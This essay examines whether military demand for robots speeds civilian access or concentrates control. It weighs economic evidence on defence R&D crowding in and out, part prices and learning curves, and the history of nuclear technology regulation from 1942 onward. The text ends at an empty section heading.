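# Military robotics, the pace of technology and civilian access to it

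## The argument and what would test it

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to move and act without a person on board. They include aircraft, land vehicles, boats, submarines and, more recently, machines with legs. Some are steered by a distant operator, others navigate on their own, and a few can pick out a target. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into what it finds. It can hunt radars without an operator, and until about 2015 it was the main weapon of its type in service. The numbers have grown since then, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 loitering munitions from 16 countries. It also describes Replicator, a Pentagon programme that aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems within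 18 to 24 months.

Military robots use much the same chips, motors, cameras and software as warehouse robots and delivery drones, so what armies buy may affect everyone else a good deal, though people disagree about how. Some expect military demand (armed forces' spending on research contracts and finished equipment) to bring advanced robots sooner and leave states and a few suppliers in control of them. Others expect open designs, cheap parts and published software to give the general population the same capability whatever armies do. The usual analogy for the first view is nuclear energy, and for the second, computing.

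### Some terms

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. In *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*, a review for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, White, Bell and colleagues (1996) found that different groups bent this definition to support their positions. They also relay the point that an item can be dual-use and still have only military users, because of its cost, its performance or the regulations around it, so calling a robot dual-use doesn't mean civilians will get one. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, apply the term more broadly, to any technology with a benign purpose and a possible harmful one. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, which is written for company founders, treats dual use as a strategy for choosing customers.

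Spin-off is the movement of military technology into civilian use. The microwave oven, which came out of radar research, is the classic example. Spin-on is the movement of civilian technology into military use, as with the US Air Force's KC-10 tanker, a modified DC-10 airliner.

Crowding out happens when military demand reduces what civilians can research, buy or do, either by taking inputs they need or by leading to restrictions. Crowding in happens when military demand increases civilian research or supply.

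### The argument that armies will keep control

1. Armed forces want robots and will pay for early, imperfect ones. A machine that takes a soldier's place in a dangerous building may be worth buying long before it is reliable enough for a factory or cheap enough for a household.
2. Their money brings the technology forward. It pays for research that no civilian investor would fund yet, and for the first production runs, on which makers learn to build more cheaply.
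3. Secrecy, contracts and trade rules keep the result in few hands.
4. Civilians therefore get it late, in reduced form or not at all.

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company that makes a humanoid robot called Phantom, looks like a case of the first step. The company has a $24 million contract with the Pentagon and had deployed only about ten humanoids, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* in the Hindustan Times. But *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, describes the money as research contracts for trials, not a fleet purchase, and gives conflicting figures for the military price. *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), from the local San Francisco outlet Focal News, reports that federal records and experts contradict the company's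 claims about contracts and deployments. So the example is evidence of a willingness to pay for experiments, but not yet of demand for large numbers of humanoids.

Armed forces also do not always want the robots available to them. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which has been slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Rich countries with small populations may have the clearest motive to adopt military robots, because they struggle to recruit soldiers and can substitute capital for labour.

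The economist Ruttan (2006) supports the claim in the second step. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, he examined six American industries, including aircraft, computers and nuclear power, and found that military research and purchasing were important to the origins of each. One example is the Boeing 707. In the late 1940s, Boeing's engineers were considering a jet airliner, but it seemed doubtful that early sales would justify the cost of development. Boeing then won an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel B-52 bombers in flight, which solved the financing problem for what became the 707. Ruttan concludes that all six industries would have emerged substantially later without military support.

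*Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book in the Economics of Peace and Security Journal, calls the book's research too casual to support its conclusions. Ruttan himself thought military purchasing was unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technology again "in the absence of a major war".

The history of military robots gives another reason for caution. In 2001 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recount that this timetable proved far too ambitious, and they credit machine learning, a field whose software is mostly open, with the breakthroughs that now make such machines possible. This doesn't refute the second step, because an order from Congress doesn't mean the money was well spent. But it does suggest that strong demand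 for a robot is not enough to produce one until the science exists.

On the third step, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments with a lead in military AI to defend it through export restrictions, oversight of publications and limits on researchers. They also think these measures will fail to stop the weapons from spreading. That failure would not by itself keep research open, because the measures can still deprive civilian researchers of colleagues, hardware or the right to publish.

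Horowitz describes when the last step would be most plausible. A technology is hard to copy if it is very complex, has a high unit cost and has only military uses, as stealth does. If the most valuable military AI turned out to be like that, or if only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford the computing, the early leaders would keep their advantage for longer.

### The argument that capability will spread anyway

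1. Civilian markets are larger than military ones, so companies develop the underlying technology for civilian customers.
2. Researchers and companies publish their designs and software.
3. The parts are cheap, because the same components go into ordinary commercial products.
4. Capability therefore spreads whatever armies buy.

Horowitz uses railways as the historical model for the first step. They transformed the movement of armies in the nineteenth century, but commercial demand for fast shipping helped build dense networks around the world, so no country could hold a lasting lead. He thought AI might follow the same course if its military and civilian forms stayed close together, and in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* he expected its general-purpose nature to limit the advantage of moving first in most applications. *Double or Nothing?* (2020), a working paper from the University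 of Maryland, adds that private companies in the United States and allied countries did most of the work on such technologies, and that the results are largely digital and therefore easy to copy and move.

A comparison of chips supports the point about parts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the computing hardware on the V-Bat, a military drone capable of autonomous swarming, matches a small commercial Nvidia module that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The American export controls of 2023 began at 4,800 trillion. Controls aimed at data centres don't cover the chips that robots carry, and hobbyists' robots have the same weight and battery limits as military ones.

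This argument has a gap. Horowitz and the Maryland paper discuss spread from one country's forces to another's, but a technology could reach every army in the world without reaching any households. Righetti and Boulanin do extend the claim to private persons. They hold that any motivated individual or group can build their own mobile weapons from open designs and off-the-shelf components. They mean this as a warning, and a small armed drone is much easier to assemble than a robot that can work in a kitchen.

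Their remedies also bear on the second step. They oppose indiscriminate closure, but they suggest staged releases and access only for trusted users in high-risk cases. People can choose to restrict openness, so an argument based on published designs depends on engineers continuing to publish the good ones.

### Arriving sooner and staying in few hands

The argument for military control combines a claim about acceleration with a claim about concentration of control, and each needs separate evidence. Acceleration means that a technology arrives earlier, or gets cheaper sooner, than it would have without a given cause. Concentration of control means that few parties can decide who may use, make or change the technology.

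Military money can speed up a technology without giving civilians access to it. Ruttan reports that defence buyers still took almost 80 per cent of American semiconductor sales in 1960. But the armed forces also insisted on having more than one supplier for a part, a policy called "second sourcing", which helped new firms enter the industry. Military money also helped produce the Boeing 707, which was sold to airlines.

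Governments can also tighten control over technology that armies did little to create. The American visa bans on some Chinese researchers affect machine learning, where universities and commercial firms did much of the work. This may be the more worrying combination for access, because civilians would lose something they already had without having benefited from getting it early.

### Using, making and controlling

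"Civilians get the technology" is too vague to test. Decentralisation, the spread of a technology among many independent holders, can happen at three levels: using the technology, making it, and controlling its design and software.

Someone who owns a phone can use it to film, navigate and talk to almost anyone. She could not make one, and in most cases she cannot change the software it runs on. The manufacturer decides what the next update does and when the updates stop. Billions of people use phones, but a small number of companies make and control them.

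A household robot could easily follow this pattern, and both sides would then cite it as evidence. One side would point to how many people own the robots, and the other to who can switch them off. Neither would be wrong, so any claim about access has to state the level it refers to.

### How military demand could crowd civilians out

Crowding out could work through six channels. Some can run in reverse, and economists have tried to measure how strong the channels are in defence research.

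- Skilled people. An engineer who works on a weapon is not working on a farm robot, and training another takes years. Horowitz reports the opposite complaint as well, that commercial demand for a limited stock of AI engineers holds military projects back. Companies can usually pay more.
- Parts and materials. Large military orders can leave civilian makers waiting for motors, batteries or chips, or paying more for them, until suppliers expand. National Defense University's *Autonomy & Robotics at the Crossroads* (2025) lists dependence on foreign suppliers among the weaknesses of the American defence industry and wants the Pentagon to secure its supply chains. Civilian firms may need the same suppliers.
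- Investment. Public research money can drift towards subjects with a military use. In Europe, Schaer (2026), in *Military or Civilian?*, describes leaders dismantling a decades-old separation between civilian and defence research, with the European Commission breaking precedent over its Horizon research programme in 2025. Defence contracts can also support firms whose main product is civilian. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* describes open calls by the US Air Force that encourage companies to adapt what they are already developing for private markets.
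- Secrecy. Classified results do not reach civilian engineers, and the people who know them may be unable to travel or publish. Stowsky (2004), in *Secrets to shield or share?*, thought this self-defeating in digital technology: in SSTI's summary of his paper, shielding information risks both commercial leadership and security. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recall Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to found China's rocket programme.
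- Trade and product rules. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of most new humanoid models, partly in the name of "dominating on the battlefield". To escape the foreign-made label, a robot needs domestic components worth over 65 per cent of its cost through 2028, and 75 per cent from 2029, as the Hindustan Times reports. Such a rule reaches a civilian buyer who has no dealings with an army at all. It reaches Foundation too, which buys some of its parts in China.
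- Designs fitted to military needs. A company that builds for an army may end up with a product too expensive or too specialised for anyone else. White and colleagues note that military standards can force firms to separate defence production from commercial production even where the process is the same. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* found a political version of the problem in a joint technology programme of the Clinton years, where it was hard to stop defence needs from squeezing out commercial ones.

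### Four questions for any case

Civilian scarcity after military interest does not by itself confirm the control argument, nor does a robot on sale in a shop confirm the other argument. Four questions help to distinguish the two.

1. Did military demand bring the technology forward, and compared with what? The money and engineers had other uses. *War and Technological Progress*, a draft book section on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that the usual case for war as a spur to research ignores this opportunity cost. Beating a world with no research at all is easy. The harder comparison is with the same resources in civilian hands, and nobody gets to observe that one.
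2. Who controlled it meanwhile, and how? A patent, a security classification, an export licence and a lack of rival factories all leave few parties in charge, but they end in different ways and on different timescales.
3. When did civilians get it, and at which level? The date of the first product on sale says something about use and very little about who can make the thing or change its software.
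4. What decided the outcome? Civilians may lack a machine because a government withheld it, or because it cost too much and did nothing they needed. Only the former supports the control argument. In the same way, a technology that became common because a government chose to release it is weak evidence that capability spreads whatever governments want.

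## What defence spending does to civilian research and supply

Of the six channels, parts are the easiest to measure, because a military order for motors or batteries affects prices like any other large order. It raises them at first and may lower them later. The effect of defence research funding is harder to measure. Economists mostly agree that it leads to some additional private research in the first few years, but they know much less about how much of that effect remains after fifteen years.

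### The price of a part

Suppose armed forces start buying a part that civilians also use, such as a small electric motor, and their orders equal a share *m* of what the market sold before. The effect on civilian buyers then depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which makers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, *d*, is the percentage by which civilians cut their purchases for the same rise.

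The army's motors must come from extra production or lower civilian purchases. The price therefore rises until the two together equal *m*, an increase of about *m*/(*s*+*d*). Civilian purchases fall by about *d*·*m*/(*s*+*d*). Both formulas are approximations for modest changes in a market where everyone pays the same price.

The table shows this calculation for a military order worth 20 per cent of the market, with *d* at 0.5. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real part.

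| | Supply responds slowly (*s* = 0.3) | Supply responds quickly (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | up 25% | up about 6% |
| Civilian purchases | down 12.5% | down about 3% |
| Total output | up 7.5% | up about 17% |

The two columns can describe the same market at different dates. In the first months, the factories are full and cannot make many more motors at any price. Once the makers have built new lines, a small price rise leads to much more supply. How long civilians face the conditions in the left-hand column depends on how quickly factories can expand and whether their owners believe the military orders will last. A maker who expects the army to stop buying after a year may keep charging the high price rather than add capacity.

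The average also doesn't show which buyers drop out. A company whose farm robot needs that exact motor will probably pay the extra 25 per cent, while a student building a robot at home may give up. Civilian buyers may also have to wait longer, because the Defense Production Act lets the American government make suppliers fill defence orders ahead of civilian ones.

### Learning by making more

Over a longer period, military orders can make a part cheaper, because makers get better at producing something as they produce more of it. Unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant share each time cumulative output doubles. Wright (1936) described this learning curve in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, finding that the labour needed for an aircraft fell by about a fifth with each doubling.

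In another invented example, a new robot joint has the same 20 per cent rate. Makers have built 1,000 of them, and the latest costs $1,000. Civilian orders alone would bring the total to 2,000, which is one doubling, and the cost to $800. If an army orders another 14,000, the total reaches 16,000, which is four doublings, and the cost falls to about $410. The example shows how much an early military buyer can lower the cost.

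The effect is far weaker for a part that is already common. If military orders add 20 per cent to the output of a motor already made by the million, cumulative output can never be more than 20 per cent higher than it would have been without them. That is about a quarter of a doubling, which lowers the cost by at most 6 per cent. This wouldn't offset a 25 per cent price rise during the shortage.

Military buying helps civilians most when a product has almost no market yet, and joints for humanoid robots look close to that case. It does the most harm when a product already has many buyers and its suppliers are slow to expand. Drone motors, which have run short during the current American buying programme, look closer to this second case.

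Civilians benefit from what manufacturers learn on military orders only if the army buys products similar to the ones civilians buy. A manufacturer that builds motors to a special military standard, on a separate production line, may learn little about making ordinary ones. A manufacturer without competitors can also keep any savings instead of lowering its prices.

### Research money and private research

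In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research money replaces private research or adds to it. Their main data cover 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. A second dataset follows about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015. They count research as private only if companies both carry it out and pay for it, so a government contract does not automatically add to the total.

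Governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, which would make the money look more effective than it is, or to failing ones, which would make it look less effective. The economists therefore needed changes in public research funding that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects, and they looked for them in defence budgets. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change these budgets regardless of how well an industry such as instruments is doing. American defence research spending rose under Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of September 2001.

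They therefore built an instrument, a variable that stands in for the part of public funding driven by outside events. For each country, they divided each year's total defence research budget among industries in fixed proportions. They took the proportions from American and French data, weighted by how closely the country's patents resembled those of the United States or France. When the total rises, the predicted increase is large for aerospace and almost zero for textiles. If private research then grows faster in the industries with larger predicted increases, the public money is probably the cause.

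On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons. A public contract can pay for a laboratory that the firm also uses for its own projects, knowledge can pass to other firms in the industry, and public money can help firms start good projects that they couldn't borrow enough to fund.

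The estimate is fairly imprecise. The preferred figure in the paper's 2020 revision is 5.2 per cent, and the reported standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 9 per cent. The effect on individual French firms is much smaller, at 1.2 per cent, and its interval includes zero. The gap between the firm and industry figures may partly reflect the responses of neighbouring and rival firms, which the industry figure also includes.

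The effect also crossed borders, as more public research in one country was associated with more private research in the same industry in countries close to it in income, distance or technology. This fits Horowitz's comparison with railways, but it does not show that anyone outside the companies doing the research gained access to the results.

For robots, a check that Moretti and colleagues ran on their method may matter more than their main result. They repeated the analysis with military spending on things other than research, including purchases of equipment. If companies did more research mainly because they expected to sell to the army, this spending should also have predicted private research, but it did not. The question is still open, because they also cite a study by Draca (2013) that links American procurement contracts to more patents and research at the firms that win them. But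 the evidence for crowding in mainly concerns research contracts rather than purchases of finished products, such as an order for 10,000 drones.

### Why other figures are in circulation

The November 2019 version gives an estimate of 4.3 per cent, while later versions give 5 to 6. In the 2019 version, Moretti and colleagues controlled for the level of each country's GDP. By August 2020 they had added a separate time trend for each country, which probably explains at least part of the difference, since the estimate rose again, to 7.8 per cent, when they let the trends curve. The August version still has its 2019 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper number, so "the 2019 working paper" can mean either version.

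The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has helped to spread two misreadings. ITIF linked the 4.3 per cent increase in private research to a 10 per cent rise in *defence* research, but the paper links it to a 10 per cent rise in all government-funded research in an industry. In American aerospace, defence made up about 70 per cent of public research in 2002, so 10 per cent more defence research would mean only about 7 per cent more public research and, by the later estimate, about 3.6 per cent more private research.

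The other misreading is in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), which claims that each dollar of American defence research brings another 52 cents of private research. This seems to treat the estimated elasticity, 0.518, as a dollar amount. An elasticity relates percentage changes, so converting it to dollars requires multiplying it by the ratio of private to public research, which differs enormously between industries. In American aerospace the result is about 64 cents per dollar. At the average for the OECD data, Moretti and colleagues get six dollars, because in most of those industries companies spend far more than governments do. For French firms they get 85 euro cents per euro.

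A study of American states by Pallante, Russo and Roventini also found crowding in, but at about a quarter of the OECD rate. According to the summary in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (January 2021), 1 per cent more military research funding raised private research by 0.11 to 0.14 per cent.

### The supply of engineers

Extra research spending may raise researchers' pay instead of producing more research, because most of the money goes on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) compared federal research spending with the pay of American scientists and engineers. Pay rose significantly when spending rose, most of all in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

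His result also applies to companies that get no government money. They hire from the same pool of engineers, so they have to pay the higher salaries too and can afford fewer people. In the price formula, engineers are a part with a very low *s*.

In 2019, Moretti and colleagues found that companies took on more research staff and that pay rose only a little, which suggests that engineers moved in from other industries or from abroad. In the revised paper, the simple correlations still support this, but the estimates that use the defence instrument are too imprecise to settle the matter, both for the OECD countries and for individual French firms. If engineers did move in from other industries, those industries lost them, and a study that looks at one industry at a time can easily record the move as a gain.

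Khan (2015), in *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, found that the American Civil War drew people who had other valuable work to do into the market for military inventions, while the financial returns to inventors fell. She calls this a significant but temporary misallocation, because rapid catching up followed the peace. Inventors of the 1860s could perhaps return to civilian work more easily than an engineer who has spent ten years on classified guidance software.

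In autonomous systems, expertise has recently moved the other way. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) describes it shifting from military to commercial employers as the market for commercial drones and driverless vehicles grew, and warns that governments could lack enough people to build or supervise such systems safely. The problem Goolsbee described would return if military budgets grew quickly just as private money became scarce.

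### What remains after fifteen years

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tracked the effects of research funding over a longer period. They examined every significant postwar change in research appropriations for five American agencies or their predecessors: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Using data from 1948 to 2021, they isolated the changes that did not respond to economic conditions and traced what happened to the whole economy over the next 15 years. Their main measure was total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't account for.

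An increase in government funding for non-defence research large enough to raise the government's accumulated research capital by 1 per cent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 per cent, with the clearest gains after eight to 15 years. The estimated return on such research is 140 to 210 per cent.

They found no lasting gain from defence research. In their baseline estimate, productivity is somewhat higher between the second and eighth years, after which the effect disappears. Their estimates vary so much between specifications that they call the results inconclusive, and defence research may take more than 15 years to pay off outside the armed forces. Secrecy could explain a weaker effect, because much of the work is classified and the government sometimes puts a secrecy order on the patent itself. Another possible explanation is that defence money goes largely to development,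 which receives up to 66 cents of each extra dollar. Up to 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar goes to basic research, which other people can more easily build on.

This study and the one by Moretti's team cover different periods after the money arrives, which is why they seem to disagree. The OECD estimate concerns private research in the following year. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find an initial rise, with private research capital up to 85 cents higher after about five years for each extra dollar of defence research capital. Later it falls to as much as 88 cents below where it would have been. The private response to a non-defence increase is smaller, peaking at 20 cents.

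The reversal may happen because the defence money itself goes away. In their estimates, an increase in defence research funding is eventually followed by cuts at companies, universities and government laboratories. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) adds that when the US government has recently tried to reduce its deficit, the research cuts have fallen largely on defence. A company that hires during a military boom may have the wrong staff and the wrong products a few years later. The first model of a civilian robot could therefore go on sale sooner because of a boom, but with no one left to improve it afterwards.

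Even on the more favourable evidence, the effect on the wider economy is small. After September 2001, American defence research rose from 0.45 to 0.60 per cent of GDP. Moretti and colleagues estimated that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth, before counting the cost of the taxes or cuts that paid for it. They also note that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, so their result is no reason to prefer it.

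*The Economics of War* (2026) presents a model of economic growth in which a little military spending can help and a lot hurts. If the military takes a share *x* of output, only 1−*x* is left for civilian use, while productivity changes by a factor of 1+φ*x*−χ*x*². Here φ stands for the benefits of defence research and of learning in production, and χ for secrecy, misallocation and over-specialisation. Growth depends on the product of the two factors, so at low levels of spending it rises only if φ is greater than 1. The model assumes that growth rises and then falls as spending increases, so it can't be used to determine whether more spending would help or hurt a particular country.

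### The terms of the contract

How a military funds research also affects what civilians get from it. Economists had an unusually good chance to see this because the US Air Force ran open and conventional competitions for small research contracts at the same time. It specified what it wanted, sometimes very narrowly, in the conventional competitions and let firms choose what to propose in the open ones.

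*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) compared firms that narrowly won a contract with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on new technology, but it did make the firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme, so some companies came to specialise in winning small research contracts.

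The open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer ties to the Pentagon, which might have done better anyway, but the economists present evidence that openness also mattered. However, the contracts were small and early-stage, and an army can more easily let a start-up propose an idea than let a manufacturer redesign a vehicle the army has already ordered. The finding is about research, and most of the money for robots will probably be spent on production.

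State demand for facial recognition in China shows that commercial success and political control can grow together. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) matched records of government contracts with data on local protests and on the software that firms released. The buyers in the study were mainly police forces, not armies. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and those purchases made later protests less likely. The firms that won the contracts then produced more software for both the state and commercial customers, and were more likely to export.

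An earlier paper by three of the same economists, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, explains part of the mechanism. Some public security contracts gave firms access to large amounts of government surveillance video. A firm can train its software on this data for the police and then reuse what it has learnt in a product for shops or offices, because data, unlike a motor, is not used up by the police. Firms whose contracts came with more data produced more commercial software afterwards.

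Both sides of the argument about military robots could cite this case. The technology came sooner and reached ordinary businesses, and the economists detected no harm to firms without contracts, so by the usual measures this was crowding in. But the technology also helped the state prevent protests, an effect that wouldn't show up in a count of commercial products.

### Ruttan's general-purpose technologies

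Ruttan made a broader claim about military funding than any in these studies. It concerns general-purpose technologies, which many industries adopt and build on. His examples go back to the nineteenth century, when American armouries spent decades learning to make muskets with interchangeable parts. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles later adopted the methods. He thought private investors had little reason to develop such technologies quickly, because the rewards were distant and went largely to other people.

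Regressions on one-year changes in research spending cannot test this. If military money produced one computer industry and many failures, the average return might look poor even though the historical effect was huge. A historian who starts with six successes cannot easily tell how often the same spending failed. Both kinds of evidence are consistent with the military occasionally making a big difference in a new field and usually making a small one in an old field, as the learning curve would also suggest.

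Fighting a war and preparing for one can affect technology differently. Moretti and colleagues mention historians such as Milward, who argued that wars tend to slow technology because armies in a hurry order more of what already works. Much of what Ruttan describes comes from the Cold War, when the Pentagon could wait many years for a result. He doubted this would happen again because he saw defence agencies moving towards short-term tactical needs, in an economy that had grown too large for them to have the same influence.

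Figures on world research spending support his view. *The Global Research and Development Landscape and Implications for the Department of Defense* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) puts American defence research at about 36 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960 and roughly 4 per cent in 2016. The share fell because research spending by companies and other countries grew much faster. The Pentagon's research budget in 2016 was still $78 billion, more than half of everything the American government spent on research.

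*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that private investors in AI mostly back firms with commercially viable products and steady revenue, and that few of these firms develop technology specifically for the military. They usually build something general and let the Pentagon adapt it later. This weakens the second step in the argument for military control, at least for software, because an institution with 4 per cent of the research has much less influence over the direction of technology than one with 36 per cent.

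The Pentagon still has some influence, because the 4 per cent is an average across all fields, from cancer drugs to car engines. It may be the largest customer in a field with few private investors.

### Robots inside the averages

None of the industry studies has a category for robots. Statisticians would count a legged robot's motors under machinery, its cameras under instruments, and its software under a third category. The OECD data also end in 2009, before cheap drones and most modern machine learning.

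Aerospace dominates the defence figures. In the French sample, aerospace, rail and ship companies received €31 billion of the €57 billion in defence research subsidies. Only 133 electronics firms and 115 software and data firms received any over 36 years. An estimate based so heavily on large aircraft companies may be a poor guide to a start-up with 30 employees, where one military contract could occupy the whole engineering team.

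Military spending can also reduce innovation in one field while increasing it overall. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) compares patents across countries after sudden increases in military spending. Its main results suggest that innovation as a whole increased, but environmental patents fell immediately by 10 per cent and were still down a year later, before returning to trend. The paper attributes this fall to the few links between green technology and military research. Results for NATO countries alone are less clear and may point to a general decline in innovation.

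Some parts of robotics will probably gain from defence spending, since the field has far closer links to military research than wind turbines do. One example is navigation over rough ground, which farms need as much as armies do. A robot that helps an old person out of bed needs soft materials, very cautious control and a low price, and few military contracts will fund work on these. Both kinds of work would appear in the statistics as robotics research.

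The studies also measure what companies spend, which is a poor guide to what civilians can buy, build or modify. A firm that doubles its research spending but sells only to governments would still count as crowding in. To test whether military orders reduce the parts and engineers available to civilian robotics, researchers would need the prices and delivery times that small civilian buyers face for motors, batteries and sensors before and after a large order, as well as data on where engineers went to work.

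## Nuclear technology from 1942 to today

The history of a technology can show who ends up controlling it, which spending data cannot. Nuclear technology is the strongest case for the argument that armies will keep control. The US Army built the first large plants in secret, the American government then took ownership of the fuel, and eighty years later private citizens still have no reactors. The law was only one reason for this, and some of the others don't apply to robots.

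### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. President Roosevelt gave it tentative approval in January 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion by 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. The original estimate was about $148 million for work up to 1944. Few politicians knew what they were paying for. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the project unlimited funding.

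The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* counts 130,000 workers at the peak and compares this labour force to the car industry's. Turnover was so high that about 500,000 Americans worked on the project in total, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

It is harder to say how much later reactors would have come without all this. Ruttan claimed in his book that nobody would have developed nuclear power without military buyers, though elsewhere he wrote only of a substantial delay. The book's claim seems too strong, because there was interest in nuclear power before the Manhattan Project. Scientists reported nuclear fission in open journals in early 1939, and by May a group in Paris had filed patents on using it for power. Germany's wartime project was small and concerned mainly with reactors.

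The wartime reactors were also very different from power stations. They were built to make plutonium for bombs, and they ran at low temperatures because heat was only a nuisance. A power station needs fuel that can stay hot for a long time under intense radiation. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* calls this a fundamental technological departure. But the four new reactors that the American government funded in 1947 all relied on enriched uranium, which the wartime project had made available. The project probably saved the most time by providing this fuel and a large group of trained people. Without the project, a delay of ten years or more seems plausible, though nobody can calculate its length. But the war also took physicists away from civilian work in every country that fought.

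Moving so fast may also have led to bad choices. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* relays a claim that the project picked the wrong method of enriching uranium in 1942 by choosing gaseous diffusion over centrifuges, and that this cost over half a billion dollars and delayed the project by about a year. The claim assumes that engineers could have fixed the centrifuge's problems within six months, which can't be checked.

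### Secret from the moment it exists

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the project to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave the agency ownership of all fissionable material in the United States. Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. A company could hold this material with permission but could not own it. The Commission also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

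The Act made private nuclear power stations almost impossible. Anyone who wanted to use atomic energy commercially needed a licence, and the Commission could not license an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A reactor running on natural or lightly enriched uranium always produces some plutonium, which is fissionable.

Congress treated information similarly. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission had cleared the data for publication. Such data were restricted even if no official had classified them. A physicist working privately who found a better way to enrich uranium would possess restricted data as soon as she found it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was punishable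 by death if the jury recommended it. According to a history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the 1946 Act and its successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict information.

Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones with compensation. Inventors still had to report their discoveries to the Commission.

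Congress wanted doctors and scientists to be able to use nuclear technology, while the government kept the ability to make it and decide what happened to it. Congress told the Commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, but never enough for any one applicant to make a bomb, and to refuse licences that would encourage monopoly.

### How governments loosened the rules

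The restrictions began to loosen after five years. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share some restricted data with other countries. In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology abroad under international supervision. Research on civilian electric power became a major focus of the Commission, according to a Congressional Research Service history of energy research.

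The US Congress opened the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 by declaring that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses. The act let companies own and run reactors under licence, see some of the restricted data they needed, and patent civilian inventions. The government still owned their fuel until 1964, when Congress removed its finding that the nation's security required public ownership. But Congress added that private ownership did not reduce the government's powers of control, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. A power company can therefore own its uranium but is not free to enrich it further or sell it to whoever it likes.

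Companies were reluctant to enter the nuclear industry even after they were permitted to, because they worried about the damages they might owe after a serious accident. Congress had to limit their liability in 1957 to bring them in.

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it into weapons. Civilian help sometimes brought a country closer to a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

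The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this approach into a bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967, and obliges them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. These four states have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them, bringing the total to nine. In 1963, President Kennedy had worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s.

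The treaty regulates spread between states. Private ownership of a bomb was never part of the bargain.

### A submarine reactor on land

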